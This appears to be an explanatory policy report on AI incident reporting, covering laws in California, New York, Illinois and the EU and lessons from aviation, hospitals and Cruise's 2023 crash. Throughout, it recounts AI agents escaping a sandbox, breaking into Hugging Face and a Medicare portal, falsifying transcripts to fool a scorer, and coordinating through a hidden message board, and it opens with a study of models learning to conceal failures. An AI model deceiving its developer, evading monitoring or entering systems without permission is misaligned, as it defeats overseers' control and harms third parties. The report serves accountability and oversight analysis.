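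Hochberg finds that two other responses do not always favour concealment. The developer can fix the test so that cheating earns nothing, or reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. Rewarding honest reports was less dependable in simulations of a single network trained on many tasks, where it often failed unless the reward came before the penalty.

It is not yet known whether real language models behave like this. Hochberg writes that the model's applicability to their training "remains untested", and the earlier experiments that seem to fit it did not measure the costs and detection rates it depends on. The paper also re-examines 266 published training runs, using scores from a tool that looks for signs of deception inside a model. By those scores, 119 runs looked acceptable. Rescoring the same outputs with a frozen copy of the original model flagged 52 of those,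 and 33 of the remaining 67 still did much better on a test the model could see than on the full set. The scores therefore missed real problems. But these large gaps were less common in runs with higher penalties, so the data do not show that penalties increased concealment.

The paper's advice is useful even if its model is wrong. Hochberg recommends that developers tell an independent body which fix they applied, whether it penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether a monitor not used in training confirmed the result. When a developer reports fewer alerts after a fix, its AI models could have improved or could have become better at hiding the failure.

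### When candour pays

Some organisations benefit from reporting a failure because they can warn those affected, correct rumours and get help from outsiders. Arnold and Llerena call outside experts "invaluable" in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and many of the best questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Disclosure may also increase trust in some circumstances, which would lower D or even make it negative. The organisation would then gain by reporting, whatever the chance of discovery.

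In theory, organisations can have reasons to disclose bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead them to do so systematically. In a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, described in *Damages and Materiality*, the reputational cost of hiding very bad news outweighs the benefit, so companies disclose the worst news and hide some less serious news. OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 fits this pattern, since it announced the Hugging Face attack and kept quiet about the wiki. But the cyberattack study found that companies were more likely to hide severe attacks. OpenAI may have acted differently because it was more likely to be found out, as Hugging Face had already published its own account and was looking for the attacker.

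Ding's model also gives a reason to welcome voluntary warnings. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is that it would suffer from an accident too, it will warn only when the better defences are worth more to it than the danger of provoking a rival. Its warnings therefore lower the overall expected risk of an accident. With large outside rewards, this can stop being true, because a laboratory might issue a warning for the money even if the rival's response did more harm than the defences did good.

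Governments can make reporting a failure less damaging for companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping companies' commercial information confidential, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem first. Immunity for those who report would go further. Rules that apply to every developer would also reduce the advantage of rivals that stay silent. This may be one reason OpenAI, which had already taken much of the damage from disclosure when its competitors had not, called for mandatory national safety requirements in September (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

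Outside investigators also try to encourage candour, and this can affect what they write. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR said it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers into future investigations. It said this had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

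METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its concern was reasonable, since a developer that expects a harsh report can refuse access next time. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". The footnote is no reason to doubt METR's counts of agents and messages, but the report may describe OpenAI's conduct more gently than an investigator with guaranteed access would have.

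## Which AI incidents must be reported by law?

Developers must legally report very few AI incidents. Three American states have passed reporting laws, but only California's was in force during 2026, and it mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone. A California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The European Union's rules may not have covered the attack either, though OpenAI reported it to the EU anyway. Neither set of rules requires armies to report anything.

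### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

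New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way, as Arnold and Llerena point out, but give developers less time to report one.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours | Not compared here | 24 hours |
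| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A state oversight office | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Law firms give different accounts of when the Illinois law takes effect. Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that most provisions take effect in January 2027 and that the duties on safety frameworks and audits follow separately. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) puts the start of many of the substantive duties in 2028. Incident reporting probably starts in January 2027.

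A report can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York asks for the same four things, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A developer that learns more after filing in California may amend its report but doesn't have to, so an honest mistake could stay on file.

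The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. New York's maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the state had originally planned, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI notes that private parties can't sue under the New York law.

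The public will see almost nothing of these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with the state's rule that hacked companies must reveal data breaches. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names, so nobody could use it to check a particular company's account. If the summary listed no incidents, readers wouldn't know whether none had happened or developers had failed to report them.

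Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, could have used it. But the office has to review only the reports that developers submit.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This comes close to regulating the accuracy of official accounts, but it would probably not cover the errors OpenAI made in 2026. The company's misleading sentence about discovering "this anomalous activity" concerned who had detected a break-in, and its wrong assurance about the Medicare credentials may have been made in good faith.

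### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The shared definition covers four kinds of event. The weights it mentions are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Critical safety incident | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
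| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Nothing close to this | Nothing close to this |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt | The same |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Doubtful | Very unlikely |

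Only the deception category could apply. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena applied this test in July and found every part of it uncertain. Evidence that came out in August strengthens the case for a duty to report, but the case is still not clear.

In July the public didn't know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool OpenAI's scorer, and that some had falsified parts of their own transcripts. That looks like deception aimed at the developer. However, the agents got out by exploiting software flaws and got into Hugging Face with exposed credentials, which is different from deceiving someone.

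The deception must also serve to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, which is much like monitoring, although OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test. The falsified transcripts fit the wording better, but METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. And some of the agents' earlier misconduct took place in training, on ordinary tasks.

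Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack, which injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, was too remote from the disasters the law describes. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both as catastrophic risks. These events count only if they create a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The law doesn't define how large an increase in that risk is "material", so officials could reasonably disagree about whether an attack by 700 cooperating agents qualifies.

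Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published the best evidence of deception. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't address what the agents did to OpenAI's records.

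Snow's position shows a flaw in the law. The state needs details of an incident to decide whether the developer must report it, but the developer has those details. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

It would also be uncertain when the 15-day period began. The deadline would have been 4 August if the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face. But a company can plausibly say it discovered a critical safety incident only when it found the deception, which took weeks of analysis in this case.

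### Did it have to report the Medicare breach?

The case for a duty to report is much weaker here. The law counts only deception of the developer, so an agent could trick a government agency into handing over data without meeting this part of the definition. OpenAI's agent got past the Australian government's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The portal held health statistics, and unauthorised access to them is weak evidence of an increased risk of mass death.

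Even a clear duty to report might not have helped Australia much, because the report would have gone to officials in California. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so California's deadline would have fallen by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 15 August. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to warn the owner of the system its agent entered, and the law's list of bodies that may receive copies of reports includes the federal government and state agencies but no foreign government.

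California may have had another way to learn about both cases. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could mention incidents that don't meet the definition, but they are confidential. SB 53 expressly allows the office to pass on incident reports, but it doesn't expressly allow it to pass on the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions like this because evidence about unreleased models may be most useful to federal security officials.

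California lawmakers narrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to satisfy the bill's opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and in the same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had reason to defend his original proposal. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed.

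### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
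- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, and the site kept running. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace credentials, but it isn't clear that the cost amounts to serious harm to property. The strongest argument might concern fundamental rights, if the agents had exposed people's personal data. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, concludes that the definition arguably excludes the attack. It adds that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

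The Medicare breach is an even weaker case. The agent retrieved credentials and internal files, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has reported harm of the kinds on the list. The model was also experimental and meant for internal use. According to The Next Web's October report on the EU inquiry, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, developers would not have to report incidents involving their newest models until they put those models on the market, even though most of the 2026 agent incidents happened during testing.

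Deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. This is far more than California's four items. The updates would also make it harder to leave a mistake in the first report uncorrected.

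The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to send a first report by about 17 August. A company can sign the Code without being ready to follow it. The institute reviewed documents up to October 2025 and found no public information showing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had a framework for reporting serious incidents, though some may have had internal procedures.

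OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, and Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The report may still have been accurate, but the office hasn't published it. The investigation, opened in October, seems to have been an early inquiry. By the middle of the month, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

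Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A formal case could settle whether a break-in without physical harm is a serious incident and whether the research exemption covers an internal test that reaches outsiders. Until then, a developer can report an incident voluntarily and still maintain that it had no duty to.

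Most other countries have weaker reporting rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. China does have a reporting duty, but according to the Future of Life Institute its rules focus on illegal content and misuse by customers, so they may hardly apply to an AI agent that breaks into a server.

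### Why military incidents fall outside these laws

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army's targeting software contributed to a strike on a school, the army would have no duty under the Act to report it to the AI Office. The Act can still cover a general-purpose model when civilians use it, but that wouldn't give the office access to records of military operations.

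The American state laws regulate developers, so the Pentagon has no duty to report under them. Anthropic, whose Claude model is part of the Maven targeting system, has duties under SB 53, but it would probably not have to report the Minab strike. Although the strike killed more than 50 people, the deaths would count as a catastrophic risk only if they resulted from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. American officials say people made the final decisions, and nobody has shown that Claude influenced the choice of target.

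SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It could be argued that the strike was not lawful, since the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. But a developer has to report only what it discovers, and the military holds the records that would show what the developer's model did.

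The Pentagon must still report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, but it doesn't have to say whether AI helped select the target of a strike. The defence authorisation act for 2025 also requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A system like Maven would not normally count as such a weapon, because it helps people choose targets. Congress can ask for more, as the senators did in July, but the Pentagon missed the deadline in their letter without any evident penalty.

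The law would have to require organizations to record their use of AI before it could require them to report it. Central Command told Airwars it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had been involved in a particular strike. A ministry in that position could truthfully report no AI incidents.

### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires American companies to report agent escapes. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much that regulator could learn without relying on company reports.

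| Proposal | What it could change for incident reporting |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator would evaluate models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards that could define a reportable failure |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could ask about incidents first |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies might see incidents for themselves |

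The MONITOR Act's approval stage would do little about incidents like those of 2026 if developers only had to apply shortly before release, because the agents in those incidents caused trouble during training and testing. The SAFE AI Act looks more useful, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, which could encourage them both to prevent incidents and to keep quiet about them.

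None of the three would override stronger state laws. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, so developers could file one federal report instead of reporting twice. More state laws may follow in the meantime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Australia's plans were less definite. Its privacy law already requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but that requirement doesn't fit a company whose agent enters someone else's system and apparently takes no personal records. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting, and its promised taskforce was due to propose rules by the end of the year. The company may have useful knowledge to contribute, but it also has a stake in what the rules require. Unless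 parliament legislates, the next agency in Services Australia's position will rely largely on OpenAI's promise to report incidents promptly.

### How wide should the duty be?

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". A narrow law is cheap to follow and leaves developers free to experiment. But break-ins by AI agents were a demonstrated risk by August 2026, and the law still didn't cover them. The duty to report also mostly begins after deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so officials will learn little from the reports that they wouldn't have learned from the news.

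Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an incident on what officials could learn from it. Developers would report incidents that were unexpected, revealed advanced AI abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a security failure. They argue that because a basic report takes little work, the law can require many of them and reserve detailed reports for serious cases. They would also let a regulator adjust the list of reportable incidents as some kinds become familiar.

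A reporting law could produce too many reports if it is written too broadly. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access but found only four break-ins. A law that required a report for every sign of internet access would overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services. If the law applied only when an agent entered someone else's system without permission, Anthropic would have had four cases to report from that search. OpenAI, which notified dozens of third parties in September about a wider range of misconduct, would probably have had dozens at most, few enough for a state office to read.

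Confidentiality is a more difficult problem because companies will write more frankly if rivals and litigants can't read the result, and an unfixed security flaw should stay secret for a while. But California's permanent exemption prevents outsiders from comparing what a company told the state with what it told the public. The state could protect the technical details and still publish the company's name, the date of the incident and the date of the report once the flaw was fixed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California will need to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

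A wider duty could also give developers less reason to look for incidents. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers an incident, so the more kinds of incident the law covers, the more a search can cost the company. Anthropic might have hesitated to review 481 million transcripts if each break-in it found could have led to a fine. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, and by fining companies for reporting late but not for what they find.

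Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports for less urgent events, and a simple notice first where a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. Starting with a simple notice would suit break-ins by AI agents. That notice should also go to the owner of the system that was broken into, since a report to a regulator in California, however complete, would not have closed the security hole in Services Australia's server.

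## What do aviation, medicine and driverless cars show about reporting rules?

The AI reporting laws are too new to show whether companies will report accurately, but other fields have longer records. American pilots report their own mistakes in large numbers, partly because the reports don't go to the agency that could punish them. Hospitals miss about half of the cases in which care harms a patient, often because staff don't consider it harm. In 2023 the driverless car company Cruise reported a serious crash to the federal government on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

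### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the airline warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In December, a TWA airliner crashed into the same mountain. Reporting a near miss can help prevent deaths, but only if the warning reaches others who may face the same hazard.

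The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began inviting reports of such events in 1975. It soon decided that more people would report if the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, received and analysed the reports. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else.

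According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, without giving names. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details, puts selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals.

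The stamped slip protects the reporter if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported the event to NASA within ten days. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the violation must also be inadvertent, must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the person's first in five years. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA who sent a report, and wrote in 2021 that nobody had ever breached confidentiality under NASA's management.

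NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and more than two million in all. It has no power to correct hazards itself, but its alerts can lead to simple repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway.

The system can't measure how often things go wrong. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and the FAA warns that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Many people who could report an event never do, so the FAA advises against using the data to identify trends. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer.

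Reporting systems can, however, capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other systems also contributed reports, so if one person failed to report a collision, someone else might. Bird strikes are also easy to recognise and rarely the pilot's fault, which probably helps.

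If NASA receives a report of an accident, it forwards the report, with the sender's name attached, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB can compare what people say with flight recordings and other physical evidence, and it can also find fault with the FAA.

It did so after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The first cause the NTSB listed was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. According to FLYING Magazine, data showed more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial planes at the airport in just over three years. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) explains that the FAA did not analyse the warnings properly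 or act on them in time. The Army had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting, so its safety staff didn't realise that crews routinely flew too high.

### What hospitals fail to record

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the US health department's inspector general, compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' medical records. The inspector general randomly selected 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and doctors examined the suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

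Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. They had reported every fall, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train staff to report it, but an infection can develop slowly and may look like a normal risk of treatment. For the study, hospital administrators were asked why staff had not reported the other events.

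| Administrators' explanation | Share of all harmful events |
|---|---|
| Staff commonly report this kind of event but didn't this time | 25% |
| Nobody had made an obvious mistake | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Other reasons, or none given | 11% |

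The shares add up to slightly more than 86% because of rounding. They are second-hand, since administrators were explaining their staff's behaviour about two years later, but they suggest that most failures to report were not deliberate concealment. AI developers' staff can also come to see misconduct as normal. When OpenAI's on-call staff recognised that agents were using a package store as a message board, they advised that the test did not need to stop.

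The inspector general repeated the comparison for patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had still missed about half of the harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* puts the figure at 49% and says the inspector general could not determine whether hospitals had captured another 16%. Hospitals had therefore clearly captured only the remaining 35% or so.

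The earlier figure of 14% and the later figure of 35% are not directly comparable because the later study also counted other ways of detecting harm. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without staff becoming much more likely to report it.

Narrow definitions were again a large part of the problem. Hospital staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Some hospitals required a report only when an event caused serious injury or death, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. California's AI law has a similar weakness, since it mostly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone.

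Hospitals have failed to report patient harm they knew about, even when the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 events that federal or state rules required them to report to the authorities. The sample is small, but the 15 were among 94 events already in the hospitals' own records, so ignorance can't explain the failure.

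### What Cruise left out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise sets out the rules in force at the time of the company's 2023 crash. A company had to report within one day of learning of a crash, update the report on the tenth day, and file again the following month if it learned anything important. It had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

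Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was under it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company began briefing officials the next day. The figure comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to review the company's response, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. The firm found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. Staff planned to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself".

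| Audience | Date in 2023 | What Cruise gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | From 2 October | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman |
| NHTSA, in a meeting | 3 October | A spoken summary without the dragging; the part of the video that showed it did not play |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | 3 October | No mention of the dragging; the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played |
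| City transport, police and fire departments | 3 October | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees |
| NHTSA, in writing | 3 October | A one-day report without the dragging, after sending the full video separately |
| NHTSA, in writing | 11 October | The same account, with the statement that there were "no updates" |
| NHTSA, in writing | 3 November | The first written report that mentioned the dragging |

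The October 11 report shows how carelessness can produce a false statement. A paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "In particular, any status on the ped?" One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of the woman's condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no new information of any kind, and filed the report. There is no sign that a lawyer reviewed it. Cruise corrected the account in November only after pressure from GM, and one employee still thought the correction unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover the dragging.

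By then regulators had found out about the dragging. NHTSA had received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise, and one of its officials raised the car's second movement with the company on 13 October. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California.

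Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. However, it did not interview regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions in detail but quotes nothing from GM's.

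In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, but the admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more charitable finding. However, Cruise had also sent NHTSA the video that proved its report incomplete, which suggests it may not have been trying to hide the dragging.

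Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and had to add missing details to four. Losing its permit probably cost it far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported. A regulator that can take a company's product off the road has more power over it than one that can only impose a fine of this size.

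### Why outsiders can check Waymo's figures

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had based this figure on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. The calculation is:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' injury crashes per mile)

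Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes data from the reports, so Waymo can't simply choose which crashes to count. An injury crash also tends to leave evidence that Waymo doesn't control, such as a police report, an insurance claim or the injured person's account. When an AI developer says its agents rarely misbehave, outsiders usually have no public list of incidents or independent records to check the claim against.

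Waymo still controls important parts of the calculation. The federal order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, which is why NHTSA made Cruise supply its mileage for each postcode as part of its settlement with the company. California collects mileage from companies testing there, but elsewhere outsiders depend more on Waymo's figures. Waymo also chooses which human drivers to compare its cars with. City streets and freeways have different crash rates, and people don't report every minor injury to the police, so the human crash rate is partly an estimate.

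These weaknesses make the exact reduction uncertain, but only very large errors would reverse the conclusion. If Waymo had left out half of its injury crashes, the true reduction would be 64%. If its figure for human drivers were 50% too high, the reduction would be 73%. If both were true, Waymo's cars would still have 46% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The 82% figure covers only crashes that injure someone. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not affect its injury rate.

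### What AI reporting still lacks

Five conditions made reports in these fields more complete or easier to check. AI agents and military AI meet few of them.

| Condition | Example | AI agents | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger for reporting | Hospital staff reported every fall | Mostly missing, because state laws exclude most break-ins | Missing for AI errors; the Pentagon must report civilian casualties |
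| Protection for the reporter | Pilots who report to NASA can avoid penalties | Limited to certain safety staff in California | General channels, such as inspectors general, but nothing comparable for AI errors |
| A recipient separate from the punisher | NASA receives reports and the FAA imposes penalties | Partly met in California, but not in the EU | Missing at Minab, where Central Command commissioned the inquiry into its own strike |
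| An independent way to find missing reports | Doctors checked patients' records | Traces on public websites, found partly by luck | Satellite images and outside investigators can reveal a strike, but rarely AI's part in it |
| A measure of exposure | Miles driven | Some developers publish numbers of test runs, but in no standard unit | Some counts of strikes, but not of those that used AI |

None of the reporting systems described here met all five conditions. NHTSA, for example, both receives crash reports and punishes companies, yet it caught Cruise's omission because it also had the video. Sending reports to a body separate from the one that punishes matters more when only the person reporting knows what happened. That was the case at OpenAI when staff noticed the agents' message board, which nobody outside the company could have seen.

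A confidential system like NASA's could help in such cases, but it would need changes. Pilots mainly need protection from the regulator that can suspend their licences, whereas an engineer at an AI company has more reason to fear losing a job or breaking a confidentiality agreement, so a regulator's promise would not be enough. The source of a report would also be harder to hide. Once NASA removes a pilot's name, thousands of people could have written the report, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a description of an unusual test might identify both the company and the team.

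Such a system should not replace compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely both encourages people to share lessons and holds companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. For instance, a developer might have to report every break-in to a regulator, while its engineers could report near misses to a body that cannot fine anyone.

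The compulsory system would need a trigger that staff can recognise without judging how serious the harm is. "An agent entered someone else's system without permission" is easier to recognise than "materially increased catastrophic risk", just as a patient's fall is easy for hospital staff to recognise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that officials be able to adjust reporting thresholds as the technology changes.

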